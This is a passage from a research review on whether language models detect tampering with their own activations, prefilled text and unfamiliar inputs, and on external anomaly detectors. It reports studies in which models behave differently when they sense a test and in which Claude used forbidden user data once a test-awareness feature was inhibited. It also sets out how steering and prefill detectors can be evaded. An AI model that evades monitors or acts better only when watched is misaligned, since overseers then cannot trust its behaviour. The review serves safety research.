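Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested the same OLMo-3.1-32B checkpoints with disturbances that carry no concept. They either applied dropout to the attention and MLP outputs, setting random entries to zero and scaling up the rest, or added Gaussian noise to those outputs. They disturbed every layer, but only for the tokens of one of two sentences, and asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The pretrained checkpoint already did better than chance, and all later checkpoints exceeded 95% accuracy. During pretraining, accuracy stayed near chance for most of the run and rose only in the last checkpoints, long after the model could answer simple questions about the sentences.

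Fornasiere and colleagues then showed the model one sentence and asked whether they had disturbed it. The pretrained copy answered at chance. After supervised fine-tuning, "yes" became more common as the disturbance grew. DPO made "yes" rarer both with and without a disturbance, and even more so for questions that have no correct answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads. It didn't change the model's answers when "yes" was clearly correct. They conclude that, in terms of signal detection theory, DPO raised the model's criterion (the amount of evidence it needs before it says "yes") without lowering its sensitivity.

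DPO therefore changed how the model reports this kind of disturbance, but not how it detects it. The result may not carry over to concept vectors, because noise in every layer is a much broader disturbance than one direction added at one layer, and the supervised copy that could detect the noise failed completely on concepts. The most plausible reading of both studies is that pretraining gives the model information about where a disturbance is, and later training connects some of that information to a yes-or-no answer. To test this, researchers would have to check whether the features that carry the evidence after DPO already respond before it. A probe wouldn't be enough, because probes find injected vectors even in an untrained network.

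### Detection that default behaviour holds back

Fully trained models can also detect more than they report. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues inferred this from a signal that fades in Qwen's last layers. Lindsey noticed that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in such exercises, and that variants trained to avoid refusals did better. Macar and colleagues tested the idea directly by weakening Gemma's tendency to refuse.

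At strength 2, half the usual value, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%. The model both reported the injection and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. False positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. That rise is important for monitoring because nearly all conversations contain no injection. Discrimination also improved in four other models, but by very different amounts, and the average gain in OLMo at this strength was negligible. Changing the models along a random direction instead of the one linked to refusal mostly did not help.

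The likely reason is that models learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse. To test this, the researchers trained five models on about 1,000 answer pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed an internal state and the rejected one denied it. Detection generally rose while false positives stayed near zero. Pairs that rewarded emotional language sharply increased false positives, and pairs that rewarded hedging had no effect. This suggests that the content of the denial matters more than its tone.

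These results don't rule out a general push towards "yes", which would change more answers once the default "no" is weaker. Repeating the earlier unrelated-question controls on the altered models would show how much of the gain is specific to detection.

The second intervention was a trained bias vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the output of one MLP on every trial, with or without an injection. Macar and colleagues trained it on 400 concepts, using target sentences that named the concept on injection trials and stated that there was no injection on the others. On 100 concepts absent from training, the vector at layer 29 raised detection by 74.7 points and detection with correct naming by 54.7 points. There were no false positives.

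A fixed vector can only change how existing components respond, and can't store a detector for a hundred unfamiliar concepts. The fact that it helped is therefore strong evidence that the finished Gemma already had most of what it needed to detect them. The vector helped even when the researchers injected the concept at a later layer than the vector. It contains a direction that promotes "yes" in the middle layers, and adding it suppressed the main gate feature and made features near the end of the network contribute more. The researchers think the vector lowers the threshold for an accurate report.

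The improvement didn't extend to other kinds of self-knowledge. With the vector on, Gemma's answers were about half as long in several tests, and it recognised text that someone else had written in its turn in only 16.1% of cases, down from 36.3%. It also became less likely to mention hints that had changed its answers. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, it mentioned them in 21.5% of cases, down from 37.5%. A model's success in reporting injections is therefore a poor guide to whether it describes its own reasoning honestly.

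### Training on injections directly

Preference training produced detection in the OLMo runs, which used ordinary questions and answers. Imitation also works well when the examples are about injections. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* trained small Llama models to name which of ten sentences carried a concept vector. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy, averaged over layers and strengths, rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. The gains were smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model (14.4% to 34.7%) and the 8-billion-parameter model (16.8% to 28.3%).

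The type of vector used in training and the variety of injection layers both made a large difference. The smallest model reached only 14.9% when trained on random noise vectors, and 28.2% when trained with injections always at the same layer. The model evidently learned something about concept vectors in particular, and it needed varied examples to apply it across layers. Training lowered the model's MMLU score only slightly in this case, from 49.1% to 46.7%.

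The paper also describes transfer to an untrained task, judging which of two injections is stronger. One version of the training raised the smallest model's average from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing gives 50%, so the average shows only that the model stopped doing worse than chance. The model did reach 100% at its best settings.

Supervised training can also lead to causal bypassing. Tang and colleagues found this when they trained models only on a neuron's natural values. The models' reports tracked those values closely, but when the researchers overwrote the value of a late-layer neuron, the reports mostly did not follow the change. If a neuron is active on French text, for example, a model can predict its value from the French words alone. For some early-layer neurons, the reports did follow the overwritten values, with correlations of up to 0.86.

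Their remedy was to include overwritten values in the training:

loss = w × error on natural values + (1 − w) × error on overwritten values + penalty for drift

The weight w sets the balance between the two kinds of example. Training on both made the reports follow the overwritten values at most locations and slightly improved the reports on natural values, with larger gains on text unlike the training data. Training on injected concepts has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't necessarily teach a model to read states that arise naturally.

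### Seven models trained to detect steering

*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) is the most extensive training study. It fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 500 concepts, injecting each concept's vector at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network. In half of the detection examples, the model had to name the concept. The rest included trials with a random vector of the same length or no injection, where the correct answer was that no concept had been injected. They also included trials where the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. Half of the whole training set was ordinary instruction data, to preserve the models' other abilities.

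After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections on 121 new concepts, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2% of trials. Gemma 2 9B rose from 0% to 90.8%, but Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3% and DeepSeek 7B 50.0%, and the researchers don't know why these two did worse. None of the models gave a false positive on clean inputs in the main test. When the researchers varied the position of the injection in Gemma, the false positive rate was 4% to 6%, so it may not be zero in other settings.

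Gemma detected far more injections as their strength increased, reporting none at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. It correctly denied an injection for 94% of random vectors. It still identified the right concept 89% of the time when the prompt named the wrong one, but only 70% of the time when the system text was about another concept.

The training examples taught the models to reject noise, so their success shows that they can separate concepts from noise, but not that a detector would ignore noise without such examples.

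### A detector tuned to certain directions

A better test of what the models learned uses vectors that the training did not include. Fonseca Rivera and Africa had computed their training vectors in the usual way, by subtracting average activations. For the test, they computed vectors for the same concepts in other ways, scaled them all to the same length, and measured the cosine between each one and the original vector. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

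| How the researchers computed the vector | Cosine with the original | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages (as in training) | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference of cluster centres | 0.91 | 96% |
| Weights of a logistic classifier | 0.86 | 91% |
| Weights of a ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Main direction of variation (PCA) | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

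The correlation between detection and the cosine was above 0.9, which is why the researchers call the result a geometric detector and not a generic anomaly detector. These models respond when enough of the vector lies along directions like those in their training, whereas a generic detector would respond to any vector of that length. A classical linear detector of a known signal would also depend on both strength and direction.

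The undetected vectors may hardly represent their concepts. The researchers computed them from 17 prompts per concept, so the main direction of variation may largely reflect differences between the prompts. If so, failing to detect these vectors is not a serious problem. It would be more worrying for oversight if the vectors changed behaviour effectively while pointing away from the training directions, but the table doesn't show whether they do.

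### Gradual rotation towards a shared direction

To see how the trained Gemma turns many different vectors into the same report, the researchers ran each prompt with and without an injection and took the difference in activations at every layer after the injection. They averaged the last-layer differences over the training concepts and used the result as the detection direction.

For 18 new concepts, the cosine between the difference and this direction rose steadily from about 0.2 at the injection layer to 0.75 at the last layer, with no jump at any single layer. Removing the five most important attention heads in any one layer changed detection by less than 3%, but detection could still depend on a group of heads spread over several layers, like the one Zou and colleagues found by selecting heads jointly.

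Some convergence is unavoidable, since all the successful reports begin with similar words and the last layer has to produce them. For the concept "anger", for instance, the final difference strongly promotes "Yes" and opposes "No", while the original vector does neither. A more informative finding is how simple the transformation is. The researchers predicted the final difference from the injected vector v with one formula for all concepts:

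predicted difference = Av + b

The matrix A can rotate and stretch the vector v, and b adds the same shift every time. With A and b fitted on 140 concepts, the predictions for 28 others had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the real differences. Only rescaling v gave 0.44, so accurate predictions depend mostly on changing its direction.

The causal test skipped the intermediate layers and added the predicted difference (the rotated vector) directly at the last layer. The probability of a detection report was 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 after a normal injection. Adding the original vector there gave 0.326, and adding noise of equal length gave 0.309, both slightly below the value with no injection. The rotated vector is therefore enough to produce the report, while the original vector is not. The test is weaker evidence about how the intermediate layers perform the rotation,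 because it in effect restores the final state they would have produced.

The untrained Gemma transformed injected vectors in a similarly regular way, with a cosine of 0.79 for its own predictions. But adding its predicted differences to the trained model did not trigger a report. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that training redirected an existing process towards a direction the model can report, rather than building a new process. Their conclusion fits the evidence from the bias vector, though it concerns a different version of Gemma and a much heavier form of training.

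### Costs, and detection without resistance

Training for detection damaged some models badly. Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The damage to the Qwen models was smaller. Keeping only a fraction of the change that training had made to Gemma's weights recovered part of its lost performance.

| Share of the change kept | Detection | MMLU | GSM8K |
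|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 51.1% | 13.0% |
| 90% | 100% | 58.0% | 33.2% |
| 70% | 77% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 50% | 43% | 70.9% | 78.1% |
| 0% | 0% | 73.9% | 82.8% |

Even at 90%, Gemma solved fewer than half as many mathematics problems as before. Qwen 2.5 32B also became less safe after training. Without any steering, it complied with 23% of the harmful requests in a sample from the AdvBench benchmark, up from 1%. The researchers attribute this to fine-tuning in general, which often weakens refusals. Macar and colleagues see a more specific tension between refusal and detection, since weakening refusal also improves detection. Fine-tuning the same model on the ordinary instruction data alone would help separate the two explanations.

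All five models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested were less able to resist steering after being trained to notice it. The test used 150 factual questions and vectors that pushed towards a particular wrong answer. Gemma's rate of giving that answer rose from 14.1% to 39.6%, and the smallest increase was from 24.2% to 28.6%, in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Part of this gap comes from how the test counts failures. Under strong steering, the original models often produced nonsense, which doesn't count as the targeted wrong answer. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the original Qwen 32B's replies were incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly. The figures are therefore better evidence that training didn't make the models resist steering than that it made their beliefs easier to change.

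The results for harmful requests were similar. When steered at the highest strength with a vector that promotes compliance, the trained Qwen complied with 55% of requests and the original with 19%. Of that 36-point gap, 22 points existed before steering. But steering raised the trained model's compliance by 32 points and the original's by only 18, so detecting the vector gave no protection.

The researchers think this happens because the signal for the report doesn't feed back into the computation that produces other answers. Training didn't encourage such feedback, because the model learned only to report injections, not to answer correctly despite them. A model that can't undo steering could still detect it and behave differently during safety tests that rely on it. Resisting steering would probably need its own training objective, and it is unknown whether a model can learn to resist without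 losing some of its ability to detect.

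## Reactions to off-topic output, altered messages and unfamiliar inputs

In most experiments so far, researchers told the model that someone might have altered its activations and then asked about it. An overseer would also like to know whether models detect irregularities that nobody has mentioned. Some ordinary behaviour suggests they do. A model may break off an answer that has drifted from the question, or decline to answer because it doesn't recognise a name.

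A component that only recognises content, like the bread feature described earlier, could produce such reactions. A component that detects irregularity itself has to respond to a mismatch between content and its context. To tell the two apart, researchers have to keep the content the same and change the context.

### Recovery from irrelevant steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday tasks, such as folding a fitted sheet, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. The prompt didn't mention steering. Each steering vector was the direction of one sparse-autoencoder feature (the paper calls these latents), and they added it at every token of the reply. They excluded abstract features because drift towards a vague topic is harder to detect.

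Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped mid-answer and started again. In one trial, it was asked how to calculate a probability while a steering vector for body positions was active. It began with standing, sitting and lying positions, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability. The vector was still active during this second attempt, which contained a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

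The researchers adjusted the strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Claude 4.5 Haiku did the scoring. It also divided each reply into attempts, counting a new one only where the model explicitly started over. The main measure is

recovery rate = share of replies with a restart × share of restarts that improve the answer

Llama 3.3 70B had a recovery rate of 3.8% (7.4% × 51%) over 4,877 trials. The four smaller models, from the Llama and Gemma families, all recovered in less than 1% of trials. The models also differ in architecture and training, so the comparison can't show that size explains the difference. Vectors computed from Wikipedia articles gave Llama 3.3 70B a similar recovery rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse-autoencoder directions. The measure misses any reply that returns to the question without explicitly marking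 the return.

The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering, so these models don't habitually restart on such questions. But the unsteered answers scored 90.9 on average, which left almost nothing to correct, so this control can't show whether the models restart in response to the vector or to the bad text it produced.

When the prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of replies and recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%, but the share of restarts that improved the answer hardly changed. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic replies that wander off topic, admit the mistake and then answer properly, computing the loss only on the correction. The model then restarted more often, but its restarts were no more successful. A phrase such as "wait, that's not right" is therefore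 weak evidence of effective monitoring, since a model can learn the phrase without getting better at correcting itself.

### The features linked to restarts

To find components involved in the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues shuffled Llama's unsteered answers to 38 prompts, so that an answer about omelettes might follow a question about quadratic equations. They then searched for features whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs. This is a good way to look for irregularity detectors because both sets contain the same answers, so a feature for cooking would be about equally active in each.

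The search returned 26 features. Setting them all to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of replies, and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts were about as good as before. When the researchers zeroed random features with similar activity, restarts rose slightly, to 7.9%. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarting, but about three quarters of the restarts happen without them.

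It is less clear that these features detect off-topic text. McKenzie and colleagues report that roughly half are more active when the answer fits the question, though their figures for individual features are slightly more favourable to the off-topic interpretation. Fourteen were clearly more active on mismatched answers, four were slightly more active on them, and eight were more active on matching answers, some only slightly. The automatically generated labels do not help much either. The feature with the largest difference is labelled "Technical term definition transitions", and another label refers to the acknowledgments sections of academic texts. The researchers first called the set "off-topic detectors" but dropped the name after reviewers objected.

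In a test on 20 new prompts, with about 240 trials in each condition, the model restarted 23 times with no features changed and 14 times with all 26 set to zero. It restarted 13 times when the researchers zeroed only the 18 features that favour mismatched answers, and 11 times when they zeroed only the other eight. If the 18 were the detectors and the eight were irrelevant, zeroing the eight should have left the count close to 23. The researchers suggest that the eight may have an inhibitory or gating role, but with so few restarts, chance could explain much of the pattern.

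The timing fits a detector of off-topic text. In 146 successful recoveries, the features were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in replies that needed no correction, and still 2.1 times as active after the restart. But a feature that only tracks whether the text fits the question would behave the same way, whether a vector or a bad prompt caused the drift.

### Whether the text alone is enough

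To separate the effect of the text from that of the steering vector, McKenzie and colleagues used the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic replies as a prefill and let the model continue without steering. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of trials, depending on the length of the prefill, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of trials on the same prompts, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

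The off-topic text is thus enough to cause a restart, and steering seems to make one less likely. If a component detected the vector and triggered the correction, removing the vector should have reduced restarts. The restarts don't meet Lindsey's internality criterion, because the model could have found the evidence by reading its own output.

In a second experiment, the researchers examined why the model stays on topic after the restart even though the vector is still pushing it off topic. One explanation is that the model tends to continue whatever it has just written. To test this, they took 447 recoveries, gave the steered model an on-topic passage as long as the corrected text in each, and scored how relevant the continuation was.

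| What the researchers scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steered reply with no on-topic text before it | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of an on-topic passage | 30.4 |
| Text after the model's own restart, also steered | 54.5 |

Recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues consider the rest the main thing to explain. The model's own correction might give it better context than a generic passage, or restarting might engage internal mechanisms that resist the vector. Selection also affects the comparison, because an episode counted as a recovery only if the second attempt was better than the first. The last row of the table therefore contains only successes, while the row above it contains the model's output regardless of quality. This would produce some gap even if nothing inside the model resisted the vector.

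These restarts therefore give an overseer little information beyond what is already in the transcript. A second model reading the reply could also notice the change of subject, including in the many cases where the first model continues off topic without restarting.

### Comparing an inserted word with earlier activations

An experiment by Lindsey comes closer to showing an internal comparison. He gave Claude a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in the reply himself with a random word such as "bread". He then asked whether Claude had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

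The model could reach that answer by rereading the conversation and working out what it would have said, or by using what it had computed before the reply, including its prediction of the next word. To distinguish these explanations, Lindsey repeated the conversation and injected the "bread" vector into the activations for the sentence that preceded the inserted word. Opus 4.1 then often accepted "bread" as its own choice and invented a reason for it. The visible text was the same in both versions, so the change in the model's answer must have come from the earlier activations.

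The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words and had two controls. Injecting the vector for a different word did not have the same effect, so Claude wasn't just confused by being injected with a vector. Injecting the right vector later, over the question about intent, did not work either. If the vector merely made Claude more willing to talk about bread, the later injection should have had some effect.

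Lindsey suggests that attention heads might make the comparison. The query would represent the word in the reply, and the key what the model had been about to output. Suppose the query for "bread" is (1, 0) and the stored key is (0, 1). Their dot product is 0, so they don't match, and the model reports the word as unintended. If the injection changes the key to (1, 1), the dot product becomes 1 and the word appears intended. Lindsey did not look for these heads, so this remains a hypothesis.

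The model may not be using an intention in any strong sense. The injection could make the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" would be a reasonable association whether or not the model had planned to say it. Lindsey accepts that the model might use anything between the raw text and a late representation of the intended word. On either reading, the component responds to a mismatch and not to the word "bread", since the same word can be accepted or rejected.

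The comparison also appears to use a different mechanism from the one behind reports of injected thoughts. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best slightly over halfway through the network, and it had no effect at the layer that was best for reporting injections, about two thirds of the way through. Macar and colleagues' results also suggest separate mechanisms, since the bias vector that helped Gemma report injections made it worse at recognising text that someone else had written in its turn.

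### Style, preference and the detection of prefills

Lindsey's question about accidents directs the model's attention to one suspicious word. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied longer and more plausible insertions. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven wordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

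The researchers then inserted text that argued for the option the model didn't prefer. They placed it in the model's written-out thinking, at the start of its answer, or in an earlier turn of the conversation. After the model continued, they asked it whether any of its earlier text had been prefilled. Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged text it wrote itself, so its best balanced accuracy was about 68%. Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing.

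These rates are low partly because the model had to answer immediately. Opus 4.5 did much better when the researchers let it reason first or described the signs of a prefill. With the most effective prompt, it flagged 95% of the insertions in its thinking. Warning models before they continued also raised detection rates but produced more false alarms.

The researchers separately recorded whether the model reverted to its usual preference instead of following the inserted argument. Opus 4.5 often did one without the other:

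| Place of the inserted text | Flagged it but followed it | Didn't flag it but reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |
| Thinking | 11% | 25% |

Flagging and reverting depend on different cues. To isolate the effect of style, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the insertions without changing the argument. In Opus 4.5, rewording multiplied the odds of flagging by 4.7, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 34%. Arguing for the wrong preference multiplied the odds of flagging by only 1.7, but it multiplied the odds of reverting by 32, which would raise a rate of 3% to 50%. Rewording had little consistent effect on reverting. The other Claude models also relied mainly on style for flagging, but Gemini 3 Flash relied on preference.

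Preference has a large effect on reverting partly because of how reverting is measured. If the inserted text argues for the option the model already prefers, the model's usual answer counts as following the text. A model with firm preferences would therefore seem to resist only opposing prefills, even if it could not detect prefills at all. Reverting is poor evidence of detection, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of it to stable preferences.

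Models can also flag text based on superficial cues. In transcripts of coding tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successes. In another case, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence, and removing them changed how often it disowned the text. A model that relies on such tags is detecting specific content, which an attacker could avoid including.

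Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of inserted transcripts in which the assistant had behaved badly. This figure is hard to interpret because the model might also disown bad behaviour it had written itself, and the researchers had no such transcripts for comparison.

A better controlled test used 2,772 items in which researchers kept the conversation fixed and either left the original assistant turn in place or replaced it. Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC of the 14 models, at 0.80. But when asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never remarked on a replaced turn, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. Models likewise didn't remark on the words Cetoli swapped. Newer models aren't necessarily harder to mislead with a prefill, since Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6.

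Wang and colleagues examined only the models' outputs, so their results don't show whether the models compare the text with earlier activations, as in Lindsey's experiment, or just notice an unfamiliar style. An external classifier could also notice an unfamiliar style, so an internal signal would be more valuable if it could distinguish the model's own text from an insertion that imitates its style perfectly. The evidence so far is discouraging, because Opus 4.5 had more difficulty detecting insertions that imitated its own responses.

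### Features for known and unknown names

Researchers know more about the internal mechanism when the irregularity is an unfamiliar name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were active on the last token of one kind of name but not the other:

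separation = share of unknown names that activate the feature − share of known names that activate it

A feature that is active on 70% of unknown names and 5% of known ones has a separation of 0.65. To find general features, the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest separation across the four categories. They discarded any that were active on more than 2% of tokens in random text. The best features were in the middle layers.

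The top "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma responded to invented players and to altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". A matching "known" feature responded to the real versions. A feature for basketball or film would not explain why names that differ by only a letter have opposite effects. The features also behaved as expected on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

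Intervening on the features changed what the chat version of Gemma did. Adding the "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse nearly every question, even about famous players. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly and could make the model invent facts about people who don't exist. The researchers used vectors about twice as long as a typical activation, which could have had other effects too. A second intervention avoids this problem. They altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer write along the "unknown" direction d, which has length 1:

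new output = output − (output · d) d

If a component would normally write (3, 4) and d is (0, 1), it now writes (3, 0). Refusals fell sharply, but the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues also found part of how the features work. When Gemma recalls a fact, attention heads in later layers read it from the last token of the name. These heads attend less to unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention to a known name, and adding the "known" direction increased it. The features therefore affect fact retrieval as well as refusal.

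The autoencoders were trained on the pretrained Gemma model, but their features controlled refusals that only the chat model had learned. This suggests that later training connected an existing signal to a new response. Researchers have proposed a similar explanation for models' reports of injections.

### Default refusals compared with default denials

The circuit behind such refusals resembles the gate features in Gemma in form. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced it in Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which estimate how features influence one another and the answer on a particular prompt. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model didn't recognise the name and apologised that it couldn't say. When they asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

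The apology comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant switch this group on by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the model recognises the name, "known answer" and "known entity" features suppress both the "can't answer" features and the unfamiliar-name features, so the model can answer.

Interventions mostly confirmed this. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey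 and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

A gate feature also supports a default answer until other features suppress it. In simplified form, the two circuits are

"can't answer" = max(0, 10 − 2 × familiarity)

"no injection" = max(0, 10 − 2 × evidence of injection)

With no input from other features, both stay at 10, but this has opposite consequences for detection. In the first circuit, the alarm is on by default, and evidence that things are normal turns it off. The model can react to the name Michael Batkin without having a representation of him, because unfamiliarity is enough. In the second circuit, the model denies by default that anything is wrong, so it needs positive evidence to report an injection and does not report a vector that activates none of the evidence carriers.

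The first arrangement is better suited to anomalies that nobody anticipated, as long as the model can recognise what is normal. It can fail when the model treats something unfamiliar as familiar. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, although it did not know the answer. When the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

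The Karpathy case also shows that the circuit responds to the familiarity of the name, not to whether the model can retrieve the fact, and familiarity is only a rough guide to knowledge. Lindsey cites the separation between recognising a name and retrieving facts about it as an example of how a model can answer questions about its own knowledge without examining its own activations.

A model may also detect a problem without acting on it. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* found that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer, but that this representation is separate from its tendency to abstain. This is a reason for monitors to read the internal signal directly instead of waiting for the model to abstain.

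The unknown-name features largely meet the criteria for an internal detector, but only within a narrow range. They cover several kinds of names, are rarely active on random text and affect the model's behaviour. But an unknown singer is a very ordinary anomaly, and these experiments did not test whether the same features respond to garbled text or strange instructions.

### Features for uncertainty and staged scenarios

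Some features that look like alarms are better understood as responses to content. Ferrando and colleagues searched an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model for features that distinguish questions the model would answer correctly from those it would get wrong, excluding questions it refused. They measured the features before the answer began, so the features could not be responding to the text of a mistake. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73.

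In ordinary text, this feature activates on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a report that the cause of a fire is under investigation. It seems to represent the topic of missing information, even when someone other than the model lacks it. The feature is a useful warning of error, but a monitor that used it would also react to accurate news reports about unsolved crimes.

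McKenzie and colleagues chose another set of features by searching feature labels for words such as "apologize" and "mistake". When Llama recovered, these features became more active as the restart approached and peaked just after it began. That pattern fits features that help produce an apology better than features that detect the error, which should respond while the off-topic text is accumulating.

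Anthropic has found features that respond to staged situations, such as honeypot tests, in which developers put a model in an invented scenario that tempts it to misbehave. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" whose activity on honeypot prompts increased over training. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, such features were active on a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail, even though nobody had asked the model to look for signs of a test.

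Inhibiting the feature made misaligned behaviour more common. In one scenario, Claude had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally excluded the data, but with the feature inhibited it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the policy. In another, Claude managed a mine whose runoff was poisoning nearby villages. It normally remarked that the situation looked like a test and refused to continue, but with the feature inhibited it went on maximising production. Individual transcripts vary by chance, but the aggregate results showed the same pattern. Misbehaviour still never became more common than in Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

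These interventions show that the feature can affect behaviour, but it explains little of the normal variation in behaviour. Anthropic collected 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model to 100 honeypot prompts and used four related features to classify them. The features only modestly separated replies that mentioned a test from those that didn't. Among replies that didn't mention a test, they predicted misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance. The predictions were even weaker when Anthropic used activations from the prompts alone, excluding the model's own words.

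Results from later models are mixed. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that inhibiting the model's representations of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse, with limited effects on other tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this distinction has so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

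There are two possible explanations for why inhibiting such a feature makes a model behave worse. The model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, which would make safety tests less informative. Or the feature may help the model recognise suspicious requests, in real use as well as in tests. Anthropic considers the second possibility for Opus 4.6, and it fits the label "fake or suspicious content", which would apply to a real phishing email as much as to a staged one. Comparing the feature's activity on genuine scams and on harmless but obviously artificial tests would help to distinguish the two explanations. In either case, the feature responds to a recognisable kind of text, so its activity is not evidence that someone has altered the model.

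### Backdoor triggers and altered weights

None of these studies identifies an internal component that registers a backdoor trigger or a change to the weights as irregular. A backdoored model must contain something that responds to the trigger, because the trigger changes the model's behaviour. But that component is a content detector created by the attacker's training, and it produces the hidden behaviour instead of a warning.

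The mechanisms described above would also have difficulty detecting a backdoor. Lindsey's experiment suggests that Claude disowns a word when it doesn't match what the model had been about to say. In a backdoored model, the harmful output is what the altered weights predict, so there is no mismatch to detect. The familiarity circuit could also miss the trigger, since training on the trigger may make it familiar.

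There is some evidence that models can describe tendencies trained into them. Lindsey cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. Such descriptions would be useful to an overseer, but they don't show that a model detected a change, because one that had always been risk-seeking could describe itself the same way. Morris and Plunkett's objection about causal bypassing also applies. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' Qwen model failed to detect the misalignment direction described earlier.

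McKenzie and colleagues' search could be adapted to look for a trigger detector. Researchers would plant many different backdoors and compare the same prompts with the real trigger and with an equally odd but harmless phrase. A feature that responded to the real triggers in every model, including those left out of the search, would be a much better candidate than one that recognises a single phrase. The feature would still have to survive the training that installed the backdoor. An external detector fitted to activations from a clean model avoids that difficulty, because an attacker who later alters the model's weights does not change the detector.

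## Statistical anomaly detectors fitted to activations from outside

An external detector is a separate program that compares a model's activations with recorded examples of normal ones. It doesn't depend on what the model has learned to report. Its main weakness is that it measures how unusual an activation is, and unusual activations are often harmless.

### Fitting a model of normal activations

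The builder first runs the model on trusted data, meaning text they believe is normal, and records the activations at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a statistical description of those activations and use it to score new ones. To set the threshold, they score trusted examples that they left out of the fitting. With 1,000 such examples, a threshold just below the tenth-highest score flags 1% of them.

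The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance, usually in squared form:

squared distance = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

Here h is the new activation vector and μ is the average of the trusted ones. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to directions where trusted activations vary little.

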